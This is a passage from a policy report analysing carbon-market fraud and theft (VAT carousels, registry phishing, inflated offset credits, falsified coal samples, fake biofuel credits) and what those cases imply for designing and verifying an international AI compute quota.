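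| Treasury | | | Receives €2,000, refunds €242,000 | −€240,000 |

The missing trader sold each allowance for 50 cents less than it cost and still made €190,000. Berrittella and Cimino note in *The Carousel Value-Added Tax Fraud in the European Emission Trading System* that some fraudulent trades looked like losses because VAT rates of 15 to 25% left a comfortable margin for selling below cost. The 100,000 allowances were back where they started and still covered 100,000 tonnes. At 15 minutes a sale, the group could complete the loop in an hour and start again.

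Eurojust (2014), the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, also describes a simpler version without a loop, in which the allowances stay in the country and a business buys them for its own use. The treasury still loses money because the business reclaims VAT that the missing trader never handed over.

### How much the fraud cost

Europol, the EU's police agency, published the usual figure for the losses in *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009). It estimated that governments had lost about €5 billion in 18 months, and that fraud accounted for up to 90% of trading volume in some countries.

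The volume estimate has good support. On 2 June 2009 traders exchanged a record 19.8 million tonnes on BlueNext. The exchange then closed, and before it reopened France stopped charging VAT on domestic sales of allowances. Daily volume settled at about 2.5 million tonnes, 87% below the record. Honest traders may also have stayed away after the closure, so fraud may not explain the whole drop. But Frunza and colleagues, in a statistical analysis cited by Nield and Pereira, found that the fraud at its peak raised volumes to as much as ten times their normal level, which would make 90% of trades fraudulent.

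The €5 billion is less certain. Nield and Pereira call it disputed and say it may be too low. Europol has also given different dates for the losses. Its 2009 statement covered the previous 18 months, but its project manager for this type of fraud later told Eurojust that the losses ran from mid-2007 to the beginning of 2009, which would leave out the record months of May and June 2009.

If the treasury lost €2.40 per allowance, as in the example above, the €5 billion estimate would require missing traders to have sold about 2.1 billion allowances, slightly more than the EU allocated in a year. That is possible, since the same allowances can be resold many times, and a higher price in 2008 would reduce the number needed. But at 300 million allowances a month, it would take seven months of trading in which every sale passed through a missing trader. The loss was probably in the billions, but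 the evidence does not support a more precise figure.

Governments recovered little of the unpaid VAT in the cases that became public. In one case that Eurojust describes, the French subsidiary of a Dubai-based company bought allowances from three French suppliers, none of which declared the VAT. Its payments to two of them, including the VAT, went to accounts in Hong Kong. France and the Netherlands set up a joint investigation in 2011 and sent requests for help to seven other jurisdictions. Two years later they had frozen about $7 million. Europol (2010) reports that police across Europe raided several hundred offices and arrested more than 100 people in 2010.

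### Why Denmark's registry mattered

Thieves and missing traders both need a registry account. The EU directive allowed any person to hold allowances because lawmakers wanted a busy market. Under the 2008 registry rules, applicants had to give a name, address, email address, telephone number and proof of identity, but the rules did not specify what kind of proof. National registries decided how carefully to check.

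An account in one country's registry gave access to buyers and sellers in every participating country, so criminals could choose the registry with the weakest checks, and Denmark's attracted them. The Copenhagen Post's *Danish CO2 quotas part of colossal Italian fraud case* (2014) describes how an Italian shell company, SF Energy Trading, used the Danish registry to obtain allowances and trade them with German, Dutch, British and other Italian companies. One of its trading partners had registered at a fake address in Hvidovre, a suburb of Copenhagen. Denmark would have had to pay for better checks, but part of the benefit would have gone to the Italian treasury and others.

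### The registry thefts

On 28 January 2010, criminals posing as registry officials emailed account holders in several countries and asked for their login details. According to DEHSt (2010), the German authority that runs emissions trading, seven of its nearly 2,000 registry users provided them. The thieves took about 250,000 allowances, worth more than €3 million, from six German companies.

A more sophisticated series of intrusions followed that winter. Nield and Pereira collected the figures that national authorities published, some of them approximate.

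| Registry | Date | Allowances stolen | Returned or traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 16 November 2010 | 1,600,000 | 600,000 |
| Italy | 24 November 2010 | 267,911 | No figure |
| Austria | 10 January 2011 | 488,141 | 488,141 |
| Czech Republic | 18 January 2011 | 950,000 | 225,001 |
| Greece | 18 January 2011 | 300,000 | No figure |
| Total | | 3,606,052 | 1,313,142 |

The stolen allowances total about 0.18% of the roughly two billion allocated each year. In many registries, one username and password were enough to enter an account and transfer everything in it. The thieves split the allowances into smaller blocks and passed them through chains of accounts in other countries. The theft from the cement company Holcim in Romania was discovered within two hours, but the registry had no emergency number and its staff answered the telephone only between 9am and 1pm.

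The Commission suspended the national registries on 19 January 2011, until each met emergency security standards. Sartor counted ten that had permission to reopen by February. The last five, in Cyprus, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Lithuania and Malta, reopened on 20 April, ten days before the annual deadline for surrendering allowances.

The disruption probably cost more than the thefts. The 3.6 million stolen allowances were worth about €43 million at the price of those stolen in Germany, while the market analysts Point Carbon estimated that reduced trading cost €110 million. Daily trading on BlueNext was still about 200,000 tonnes in August 2011, down from nearly 800,000 before the thefts.

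### Which reforms worked

**Reverse-charge VAT.** Under a reverse charge, the buyer accounts for the VAT instead of the seller. In the example, the missing trader would receive €1.2 million from the go-between and no tax, so it would lose €50,000 on allowances it bought for €1.25 million. The Netherlands introduced a reverse charge in 2009, while France and the UK instead set the VAT rate on domestic sales to zero. Europol reported that trading volumes fell by up to 90% in the countries that changed their rules. The evidence is clearer than for any other reform because the rules changed suddenly and volumes fell at once.

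The fraud moved to countries that had not acted. In 2010 the EU allowed all its members to adopt the reverse charge but did not require it, and Estonia refused because it wanted to keep its tax system simple. On the Italian exchange, weekly volume reached nearly 2.8 million allowances in December 2010, up from 10,000 a year earlier. Denmark's audit office, Rigsrevisionen, and its counterparts in other countries warned that the measures were temporary and that there was still no comprehensive solution.

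**Identity checks.** After the fraud peaked in 2009, the Danish registry asked all its account holders why they had an account. Only 10% replied, and the registry closed the other accounts. Some of these had email addresses linked to Chinese fast-food restaurants and Spanish garages. Others may have been dormant rather than fraudulent, but the registry knew little about its users. From October 2010 the EU required applicants to provide proof of identity and residence, a VAT number and evidence of a European bank account. These checks stop careless criminals but are weaker against organised ones, because some of the carbon fraudsters used stolen VAT numbers.

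By late January 2011, only half of the EU's registries had adopted the new rules, and Sartor reports that the registries attacked that month were understood to be among those that had not. The more likely explanation is that countries that neglected one kind of security also neglected others. Identity checks might not have prevented the thefts, because the thieves used other people's accounts and could have opened accounts to receive the allowances in any lax registry.

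**The single Union Registry.** The move to one central registry in 2012 meant that criminals could no longer choose the weakest national registry. It also gave the Commission direct control over security, where before it had only limited powers to make countries follow its rules. There is little evidence that this reduced crime. EUROSAI WGEA, a group of European audit offices that examines environmental policy, wrote only that the change "is expected to strengthen security further". Nield and Pereira point out that a central registry is also a more attractive target. Stronger logins came in at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

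**A second approver.** Sartor describes a requirement that a second person, with separate login details, confirm each transaction. In the German case, seven of 2,000 users (0.35%) were deceived. If two approvers each ran that risk independently, both would be deceived about once in 82,000 cases. In practice, two colleagues receive the same emails and may use the same network, so the protection is weaker. The emergency standards of 2011 made a second layer of authentication compulsory, but a second code sent to the same person, unlike a second approver, does not protect against a dishonest employee.

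**Trusted accounts.** Account holders can list the accounts to which they normally transfer allowances, and the registry can treat transfers to any other account as suspicious. This would have hindered the registry thefts if a thief with a stolen login could not add an account to the list. It would not help against carousel fraud, because the participants would list each other's accounts.

**Delayed transfers.** Sartor also records a proposal to delay transfers by several hours. That might not have saved Holcim's allowances, because the Romanian registry stopped answering the telephone at 1pm, and nobody could have reported a theft just after that until 9am the next day, 20 hours later. A delay helps only if it is longer than the time the registry takes to respond. A one-day delay would also limit tax fraud by slowing each carousel loop from one hour to four days, but the group in the example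 could still complete 22 loops in 90 days and take €5.3 million.

The Union Registry's rules now include some form of second approval, trusted accounts and delayed transfers. The argument for these safeguards is based on how the earlier thefts happened, because no study has compared registries with and without each one.

**Financial-market law.** The Commission concluded in 2010 that regulators supervised carbon futures adequately but that oversight of immediate sales could improve. EU law has treated allowances themselves as financial instruments since January 2018, long after the wave of VAT fraud and thefts had ended. Romania already classed allowances as financial instruments in 2010 and still suffered the largest theft, which suggests that legal classification matters less than login security. The law may still deter price manipulation and insider dealing, but Nield and Pereira found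 no sign that either had become a serious problem in the carbon market. Some of their interviewees feared that the extra rules would burden smaller companies.

### Who owns a stolen allowance?

When a thief sells an allowance to a buyer who knows nothing of the theft, the victim and the buyer both have a claim to it. In 2011, which of them owned it depended on the country. According to Nield and Pereira, a buyer who acted in good faith became the owner in Germany but not in the UK. Of the 19 countries whose laws they list, 12 had not defined what kind of thing an allowance was.

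The Commission confirmed that stolen allowances still counted for compliance, so a power company could surrender one without loss. A bank that bought one to resell, however, risked holding something it did not own, and in some countries risked prosecution. IETA said that the law did not protect traders and that they could not protect themselves. The Commission said it had no mandate to publish an official list of stolen serial numbers, so traders relied on incomplete lists from victims and national registries.

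Traders responded by treating some allowances as safer than others. When Barclays returned to the market, it bought only from companies that still held the allowances governments had originally given them. In May 2011 BlueNext opened a separate trading zone for allowances whose history it had traced back to their issue. These precautions restored some confidence but undermined the convenience of trading interchangeable allowances. If a victim can reclaim a stolen allowance from anyone who holds it, every buyer has to investigate its past, but if the law protects innocent buyers, the victim loses the allowance once the thief sells it to one.

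The EU eventually decided to protect good-faith buyers. Its registry rules treat allowances as interchangeable and give these buyers clear ownership, even if the allowances were stolen earlier. Serial numbers still help investigators, and a registry can freeze stolen allowances before they reach an innocent buyer, as happened with the Austrian ones.

That choice leaves the victim to seek compensation elsewhere, and many registries disclaimed liability. Compensating victims with money does not affect the cap. If governments had instead issued them 3.6 million new allowances, the stolen ones would still have been in use, and emissions could have exceeded the cap by 3.6 million tonnes.

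### The same crimes under a compute quota

Whether a compute quota allows participants to sell permits determines which of these crimes it would face.

| Crime | Needs a resale market for permits? | What remains if nobody can sell permits |
|---|---|---|
| VAT fraud on permits | Yes | VAT fraud on the chips themselves |
| Stealing permits for money | Yes | Using or destroying a rival's permits |
| Running work on somebody else's account | No | The whole crime |
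| Opening accounts for front companies | No | The whole crime, if each company receives its own quota or exemption |
| Forcing a registry to close | No | The whole crime, if developers need permits before a run |

Like a carbon allowance, a tradable compute permit would attract fraud because it would be valuable, electronic and quick to sell. Countries that tax permits could apply a reverse charge from the first sale. Every participating country that charges VAT would have to do so, or the fraud would move to those that didn't, as carbon allowance fraud moved to Italy.

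Banning resale would remove VAT fraud on permits but not on hardware. *Europol Supports EPPO in Breaking up VAT Fraud Scheme* (Riehle, 2022) describes an estimated €2.2 billion fraud based on sales of electronic goods, involving close to 9,000 companies and other legal entities. The EU's public prosecutor attributed about €11.5 billion of the damage it estimated for 2023 to serious cross-border VAT fraud (OCCRP, *European Prosecutor*, 2024). AI chips would suit the same kind of fraud because they are expensive and easy to transport.

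Fraud of this kind could damage a quota that counts chips, even though it never damaged the carbon cap. Suppose a country has reached its limit of 10,000 chips. A group files false export papers for 1,000 of them to claim a VAT refund, but the chips stay in the country. If the regulator relies on trade records, it will count 9,000 chips and allow in 1,000 more, leaving the country with 11,000. To avoid this, the regulator could remove a chip from one country's count only after the destination country confirms its arrival by serial number.

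Lax checks on new accounts would also do more harm under a compute quota than in a carbon market. A new carbon account came with no allowances, so a fake company could trade but could not raise the cap. A fake company under a compute quota might receive its own allocation or exemption. Under the Diffusion Framework's exemption for small orders, for example, one buyer could have used front companies to obtain the exempt amount many times over. Proof of identity would not be enough, because each front company could have a real director and address. The regulator would need to know who controls and pays for each company, and combine the orders of companies with the same owner.

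A thief could not make money from permits that nobody could sell, but an intruder working for a rival state or developer could still surrender the victim's permits for work that never took place. Total computing would stay under the cap, but the victim would have to delay its own run. Trusted accounts would not prevent this, because no permit moves to another account. Requiring a second approver would help, and so would a waiting period before surrendered permits became unusable.

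Criminals could also steal computing directly by using a cloud customer's login. If the cloud company measured the work correctly and the victim's permits covered it, total use would stay within the cap, as it does with a stolen allowance. A limit on the size of individual training runs would be more vulnerable, because a developer that had reached its limit could continue its run on another customer's account, and the records would show two smaller runs by two companies.

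Closing a compute permit registry could do more damage than closing the carbon registries did in 2011. Power stations kept operating while the carbon registries were shut because they surrender allowances after the year ends. If AI developers had to surrender permits before a run, a three-month closure would stop all new runs, including those lasting less than a week. A state could then delay its competitors by attacking the registry, even if it stole nothing. Developers could keep working during a closure if the registry had already locked enough permits for their next runs, or if they could settle afterwards based on measured use.

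A compute quota with tradable permits would also need a rule on stolen permits before the first theft. Once a developer has used a stolen permit for a training run, nobody can recover the chip-hours. Giving the victim a new permit would raise total computing above the cap, so compensation would have to be money or permits the regulator had held in reserve under the cap. If the stolen permit has not been used, the registry could freeze it and return it to the victim. An innocent buyer would then bear the loss, unless the rules delayed payment to the seller until the deadline for reporting a theft had passed.

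## False reports and units with nothing behind them

A stolen allowance still covers a tonne of emissions, but other units have been worthless from the day they were issued, even though nobody stole, copied or resold them. Each has its own serial number and one owner, and looks the same as a sound unit because a registry shows that an authority issued it, but not whether the authority should have.

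A landfill that emits 50 tonnes without new equipment and 40 with it deserves ten credits. Its owner could get credits for reductions that never happened by overstating the baseline, falsifying the measurements, or inventing the project.

| | Claimed baseline | Reported emissions | Credits issued | True emissions | True reduction | Credits with nothing behind them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest project | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
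| Inflated baseline | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Falsified measurement | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Invented project | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

A site visit would expose the invented project, and an independent meter would expose the false measurement. Neither would reveal the inflated baseline, because it describes emissions that never happened. Falsified measurements also threaten schemes without credits, because a factory under a cap can report less than it emits.

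### Credits from Ukraine and Russia

Joint Implementation, the CDM's sister scheme, credited projects in countries that had Kyoto limits. For every credit it issued, the host country had to cancel one of its assigned amount units. This rule should have made worthless credits harmless, because a country with no units to spare had to make up for them by cutting emissions elsewhere. But a country with a surplus, like one with a loose Paris target, could cancel spare units and cut nothing while the buyer emitted more.

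Russia and Ukraine had surpluses of this kind. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) is a Stockholm Environment Institute study commissioned by the Austrian, Finnish and Swiss governments. The researchers assessed whether each project in a random sample of 60 would have gone ahead without credits, using its timeline and the developer's own arguments about costs and obstacles. For 43% of the projects, they found it implausible that credits had been needed. Those projects were larger on average and had received 73% of the sample's credits. Another 12% of the credits came from projects whose need for them was questionable. The researchers acknowledge that these are subjective judgements from limited public documents, but they applied the same tests to every project.

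The timelines are the strongest evidence, because a project that started years before its developer sought credits probably didn't depend on them. In Ukraine, 78 projects to stop coal waste heaps from catching fire earned 26% of all Joint Implementation credits. Almost all were registered in 2012 but had started at least four years earlier. Most dug the remaining coal out of the heaps, and their combined claims implied that they had produced about 30% of Ukraine's coal. Claims from Russian projects that captured oilfield gas instead of burning it implied that, without the projects, emissions from burning the gas would have risen well above any level since 1990. Adding up the claims and comparing them with national statistics would have exposed both problems without a site visit.

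Some projects were sound. Nitric acid plants, mostly in the EU, destroyed a waste gas that they had no other reason to destroy, and most of them used strict baselines. Kollmuss and colleagues gave high ratings to 97% of Germany's credits and 70% of Poland's, but had significant concerns about more than 80% of those from Russia and Ukraine.

By March 2015 countries had issued almost 872 million credits. If three-quarters represented no real cut in emissions and 95% of those came from countries with a large surplus, the credits allowed about 620 million tonnes of extra emissions. The study rounds this to 600 million. Companies in the EU carbon market had used more than 560 million of the credits, which may have weakened the market's cap by about 400 million tonnes, or a fifth of a year's allowances.

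### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

A few chemical plants increased the pollution that they earned credits for destroying. Factories that make certain refrigerants also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A plant that burned one tonne could therefore earn about 12,000 credits. Öko-Institut (2014), a German research institute, put the cost of destroying the gas at existing projects below €0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or at most €1,200 for that tonne. If credits sold for €5 each, the plant would receive €60,000. It would profit from changing its process to make more of the gas, even though burning gas that would not otherwise have existed does not reduce emissions.

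*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined all the Russian projects that earned Joint Implementation credits for destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas. Every project increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the extra. Two of the projects had at first calculated their credits conservatively, but the scheme dropped these safeguards in 2011. All three projects in the study then increased the amounts they destroyed at about the same time, according to the Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that waste gas at two plants rose with no matching increase in the main product, which makes ordinary business growth an unlikely explanation.

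Kollmuss told reporters that researchers could point to these facts but could not prove fraud. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the findings. The meters may well have been accurate, since the plants did burn the gas. The error was assuming that they would have produced as much of it without the credits.

Evidence from the CDM is mixed. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* shows that plants of the same kind produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits. A later study by the research group RFF, described in Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, found that some projects had received too many credits and others too few, and that the two errors may have cancelled out. Plants can respond to a bad incentive even when the total number of credits is about right.

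### Biodiesel that nobody made

A simpler fraud is to invent the project. Clean Green Fuels, a Maryland company, registered as a biodiesel producer and sold more than 32 million RINs, the US renewable fuel credits, without producing any qualifying fuel, according to Husch Blackwell's *Fraudulent Identification Numbers Issued Under EPA's Renewable Fuel Standard*. The EPA began investigating in July 2010 after a complaint. Prosecutors charged the owner in October 2011, and his June 2012 conviction was the first criminal one for this kind of fraud.

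Two Texas companies did the same on a larger scale. The EPA accused Absolute Fuels of creating 48 million RINs, worth about $62 million, and Green Diesel of creating 60 million, worth about $84 million, for biodiesel they never made. Green Diesel's owner pleaded guilty and admitted selling false credits for more than $29 million, according to Advanced Biofuels USA's *Biodiesel Fuel Company Owner Pleads Guilty to Fraud*.

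The three companies' fake credits total about 140 million. Judging by the figures in EPA's *Civil Enforcement of the Renewable Fuel Standard Program*, a gallon of biodiesel earns about 1.5 RINs, so the fake credits represent roughly 93 million gallons. Absolute Fuels was harder to investigate than Clean Green because it also made some real biodiesel, so investigators had to separate real credits from fake ones.

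### Forged coal samples in China

China's national carbon market has suffered from falsified measurements. It opened in July 2021 and covered 2,162 power companies that emitted about 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A power station can calculate its emissions by multiplying the coal it burns by the coal's carbon content, which a laboratory measures from samples. Each tonne of carbon becomes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant that burns a million tonnes of coal that is 55% carbon emits about 2.02 million tonnes. If a false sample shows 50% carbon, the plant reports 1.83 million tonnes, and about 183,000 tonnes go unreported.

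In late 2021 China's environment ministry sent out 31 inspection teams to test coal samples and check company records, according to Dialogue Earth. In March 2022 the ministry named four companies that had helped power stations falsify data or had failed to check it. According to S&P Global (2022), the consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou knew that some clients had not kept their monthly samples from 2019 and 2020 and advised them to prepare fake ones. Its contract promised to turn a plant's losses on allowances into profits. The same report says a laboratory in Liaoning put false dates on its test reports so that samples submitted together appeared to be monthly.

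The other two companies were verifiers, whose job was to catch this. The ministry said staff from Qingdao Xinuo mainly walked around the site taking pictures. At SinoCarbon, the people who signed the reports had not done the checks. SinoCarbon admitted negligence but blamed Covid restrictions and said that companies had deceived it with forged documents.

Zhang, the Tsinghua University professor who was the market's chief architect, argues in China Policy's *Cracking down on carbon cowboys* that many errors came from inexperience, and that some companies used loopholes in the rules on coal. Provinces rarely imposed penalties. Shanxi penalised four of its 63 companies and Anhui one of its 69, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. That could mean that there was little fraud or that enforcement was light.

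### Old oilfield equipment sold as new

German fuel suppliers must cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their fuel by a set percentage. Until 2024, they could meet up to 1.2 percentage points of this requirement with credits for upstream emission reductions, which are emission cuts at oilfields abroad. Only new projects qualified.

The broadcasters DW and ZDF compared project documents with satellite images (DW, *How a Chinese firm ran a billion-euro carbon credit scam*, 2024). One project in Xinjiang was supposed to save more than 120,000 tonnes by collecting gas. Its documents dated the start of construction to September 2020, but images from 2019 show the gas tanks already in place. The reporters concluded that at least 16 of the 66 approved projects in China were probably fraudulent. Nearly all of the 16 presented existing equipment as new, and nearly all had close links to one consultancy,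 Beijing Karbon, which did not respond to DW.

The German Environment Agency had three employees for these projects and approved them based on auditors' reports. It began investigating in August 2023 after an anonymous tip. A law firm it hired, working with a partner in China, helped it identify 45 suspect projects. In September 2024 the agency blocked credits for about 215,000 tonnes from eight projects, according to its *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*. The agency had asked to inspect 21 projects, but only five gave unrestricted permission.

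Berlin prosecutors searched the offices of three auditing companies and were investigating 17 people on suspicion of joint commercial fraud. None of the companies has admitted deliberate wrongdoing. Müller-BBM Cert said its employees had committed no crime, Verico SCE said it had no reason to doubt its work, and TÜV Rheinland said it was investigating.

The size of the loss is disputed. DW valued the suspect credits at roughly €1 billion, while an industry group claimed €4.5 billion in lost income because cheap credits had displaced legitimate products. The government declined to calculate a figure because it could reclaim many of the credits and had never issued others. According to its written answer to parliament, *Sogenannte Upstream Emission Reduction-Zertifikate* (Bundestag, 2024), the agency was already reversing about a third of the 45 projects.

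### Who pays the checker, and who gains

Under Joint Implementation, developers chose and paid their own auditors, who risked losing customers if they rejected projects and risked little if they approved bad ones. Under the scheme's Track 1, which accounted for 97% of credits, host countries could set their own rules, and no international body supervised the auditors.

One company, Bureau Veritas, audited 56% of the projects, which produced 78% of the credits. In the random sample, 77% of the projects it had approved at the outset made implausible claims, compared with 12% for all other auditors. Its market share grew towards the end of the period, which is consistent with developers preferring lenient auditors. However, some of the gap in implausible claims may reflect the countries where the company worked. In Germany, two companies audited most of the suspect projects.

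The Chinese case shows that payment is only part of the problem. Zhongtan Nengtou worked for the companies whose data it falsified, but the failures of SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo look more like careless work. China Daily wrote in an editorial that outside companies got the job of verification because many people believed that agencies with no stake in a business would be honest.

The host state may also have little reason to object. Ukraine lost nothing by issuing a worthless credit as long as it had spare national units to cancel, and the credit brought money into the country. Ukraine published most of its project documents, so secrecy was not the cause. The buyer gained too, since a worthless credit covered a tonne in the EU market just as a sound one did. Everyone in the transaction was better off if the authority issued the credit, and outsiders bore the loss.

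### How well the remedies work

If a regulator assigned the auditors, developers could no longer choose lenient ones. Joint Implementation offers indirect evidence that supervision matters. The same auditing companies worked under both of its tracks, but only under Track 2 did a UN committee review projects and have the power to penalise auditors. A considerably larger share of Track 2 credits came from project types with plausible reductions. However, Track 2 produced only 3% of the credits, and developers with weak projects had a strong incentive to avoid it. An assigned auditor may also still do careless work. Kollmuss and colleagues recommend monitoring auditors continuously and suspending those who do poor work, and warn that even international regulators know less about a project than its developer does.

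Random re-audits discourage both carelessness and bias, because auditors don't know which of their reports someone else will check. A few can be enough. If 16 of the 66 German-approved projects in China were fake, inspectors who visited five at random would have had a 76% chance of picking at least one fake, and ten visits would have raised the chance to 95%. These figures assume that the inspectors could get in and would recognise a fake. Most of the developers that the German agency approached did not give unrestricted access, so a refusal would have to count as a failed audit.

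The penalty for cheating also has to exceed the gain. The Anhui company's fine was 20,000 yuan, about $3,000. If an allowance cost 50 yuan, the fine would buy 400 allowances, while the plant in the coal example would have avoided buying 183,000, worth about 9.2 million yuan. At those prices, a company would profit from cheating even if it were certain to be caught, unless it also had to make up the missing allowances.

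Continuous metering would help most with falsified measurements. A meter in a power station's chimney would remove the need for coal samples, if the operator could not tamper with it. Metering would have done little about the Russian waste gas, which really passed through the plant, or about the German projects, where even a working meter would not have shown whether the equipment was new.

Regulators can also abolish a type of credit. Germany did so for upstream credits in June 2024, and New Zealand closed its carbon market to Kyoto credits in May 2015. This stops new abuse immediately but does not reverse past abuse. German authorities generally cannot revoke credits that a fuel supplier has already counted unless they prove that the supplier knew the credits were improper. Legitimate projects also lose their income. A plant that destroys HFC-23 only for the credits may release the gas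 when the payments stop, so Öko-Institut recommends that governments require its destruction or pay for it in another way.

### Should the buyer pay for a bad credit?

Under US biofuel rules, a company that buys an invalid RIN and hands it in has broken the law, even if it didn't know the RIN was invalid. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Settles With Users of Fraudulent Fuel Credits* describes the EPA's position as "buyer beware", with penalties of up to $37,500 a day for each violation. The EPA sent 24 violation notices to companies that had used Clean Green's credits, including Exxon Mobil and Shell. By April 2012, it had announced settlements with 30 fuel companies and exporters over credits from Clean Green and Absolute Fuels. *EPA levies administrative fines for invalid biodiesel RINs* (Krueger, 2012) reports the fines.

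One argument for this rule is that buyers are better able to repair the damage. A fraudulent producer may have spent the money or gone out of business, but an oil company can buy valid credits to replace the bad ones, so the environmental target is still met. Germany has no comparable protection once a credit has counted. It required security deposits from developers, but prosecutors suspect that the deception kept the state from collecting them. Buyers may also have more resources than the regulator. A large oil company can afford to send someone to inspect a biodiesel plant, and the risk of a penalty gives it a reason to do so.

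Opponents argue that the rule punishes victims. The Washington Examiner opinion article *EPA punishes the innocent for green fuels fraud* quotes an industry source who complained that the EPA would not say how much checking was enough. Buyers had 14 days to replace invalid credits, and Biodiesel Magazine's *Biodiesel RIN fraud causes industry, obligated parties anxiety* reports doubts that they could all comply if many fakes were in circulation. A buyer that cannot inspect every producer will probably favour large, familiar ones, which hurts honest small producers. Traders reacted similarly after the theft of EU allowances. Barclays, for example, bought allowances only from their original holders.

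The rule had applied since the programme began in 2007, but the three producers still sold about 140 million fake credits. One reason may be that credits often reached users through intermediaries. Fox Business' *Trading Company Sues EPA Over Handling of Scandal* reports that OceanConnect, a trading company, bought 27.7 million of Clean Green's credits and resold some of them. One visit by OceanConnect might have exposed most of Clean Green's fraud, but the EPA sent violation notices to the companies that had used the credits.

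Buyer liability is therefore better at restoring an emissions target after fraud than at deterring fraud. It would deter more if it applied to every trader who handled a credit and if the regulator specified which checks count as adequate. But a buyer who had done those checks would no longer have to replace a bad credit, so someone else would have to replace it.

### Worthless units under a compute quota

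A permit for a chip-hour needs no baseline, because it is a share of a fixed total. A regulator that issued only permits would avoid inflated baselines and invented projects, and would mainly have to worry about whether companies measured their chips' work honestly.

Credits would bring the other problems back. Suppose a developer says it has cancelled a planned training run of 10^26 FLOP, and a regulator awards it credits for that amount. The developer sells them to a rival, which uses them to carry out a run of that size beyond what its own permits allow. Nobody can inspect a run that never happened, so developers could claim to have cancelled runs they never intended to start.

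Efficiency credits could invite the same abuse as in the waste-gas case. Suppose a developer could do a year's work in ten million chip-hours but uses 15 million by making its chips repeat operations. The next year it stops the repeats and claims credits for the five million chip-hours it no longer uses. Accurate meters would support the claim, because the chips did run for 15 million hours and then ten million. This would be easiest to do before the quota took effect, when the wasted hours would use no permits.

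Auditors would have the same conflict of interest if developers paid them. In Christoph's scheme, a developer that could choose who sets its risk multiplier would favour a generous evaluator. The auditors in Larsen and Dean's proposal would decide which work counts as improving AI capabilities, a question as open to argument as whether a carbon project is additional. A regulator could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat a random sample of their judgements.

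A government might also gain from its companies' false reports. Suppose states A and B each have a quota of 100 million chip-hours. A's companies use 80 million but report 50 million, and A sells 50 million permits to B, whose companies use 150 million. Total use is 230 million under a cap of 200 million. A's companies surrender fewer permits and A earns money from the sale, so auditors who answer only to A's government would be under pressure to accept the figures.

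If inspectors later found the missing 30 million, the simplest remedy would be to deduct them from A's next quota. If A left the treaty, only the buyer, B, could make up the difference. Making B liable in that case would give it a reason to demand inspections in A before buying. B would have to give up later computing, since nobody can undo a finished training run. Taking the 30 million out of B's quota over the following year would avoid the rush that a 14-day deadline could cause.

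## Measuring compute and finding what is not declared

If state A's companies use 80 million chip-hours and report 50 million, nobody can deduct the other 30 million from A's next quota until an inspector finds them. The companies may have used their declared data centres more than they reported, or they may have used data centres that no inspector knew about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, treats these as separate tasks. Compute accounting checks that the declared uses of known data centres add up to what their chips could have done, while data centre detection checks that no large cluster of chips is missing from the declarations.

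Measuring compute at declared sites does little to help find undeclared ones, and vice versa. An inspector could account for every hour at the declared sites without learning of an undeclared warehouse, or find every site without learning what the chips had done.

How much checking a quota needs depends on the unit it is measured in. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on the chips a party owns requires only detecting the chips, because it doesn't depend on what they do. The same reasoning applies to the other units.

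| What the quota limits | Find undeclared sites | Record how long chips run | Check what the chips did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | No | No |
| Chip-hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| FLOP, or compute spent on a particular purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors can leave smaller users alone. These methods would miss some of the runs that draft treaties forbid, since 1,000 H100s could exceed the lowest threshold in six days.

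### Why chips, chip-hours and FLOP diverge

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices among the things outsiders could measure. Each measure describes the same site differently. Suppose an inspector examines a data centre with 1,000 H100s over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The chips run for 80% of that time. While running, they reach 60% of their peak speed, and a third of their operations repeat earlier ones.

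| What the inspector counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Chips installed | 1,000 |
| Chip-hours available | 1 million |
| Chip-hours used | 800,000 |
| Operations possible in those hours at peak speed | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Operations performed | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Operations performed, without repeats | 2.2 × 10^24 |

The evidence gets harder to collect further down the table. An inspector can count chips by serial number. An electricity meter on each server shows when its chips are running, and cloud companies already bill by the hour, so Baker and colleagues expect that counting chip-hours would take little new research. Operations are much harder to count because no sensor reads them directly. A chip may reach less than 1% of its peak speed or around 90%, depending on the work and the set-up.

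The last two rows differ because only one counts the operations that chips repeat during training to save memory. Baker and colleagues call the count without repeats "model FLOP" and the full count "hardware FLOP". If a treaty set a limit in FLOP without specifying which count applies, developers could report the smaller number.

Even a correct FLOP total can mislead a regulator who wants to limit AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, with reasoning training, which teaches it to work through problems in steps. The reasoning training for OpenAI's o1-high probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet it improved the model far more per FLOP. A quota that counted all FLOP equally would reward developers for moving their allocation into reasoning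 training.

### Comparing meter readings with declared work

Compute accounting compares a physical measurement of what a site's chips did with the work the operator says they did. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, based on chip-hours, energy and the pattern of power use.

The chip-hour method converts the declared work into the time it should have taken:

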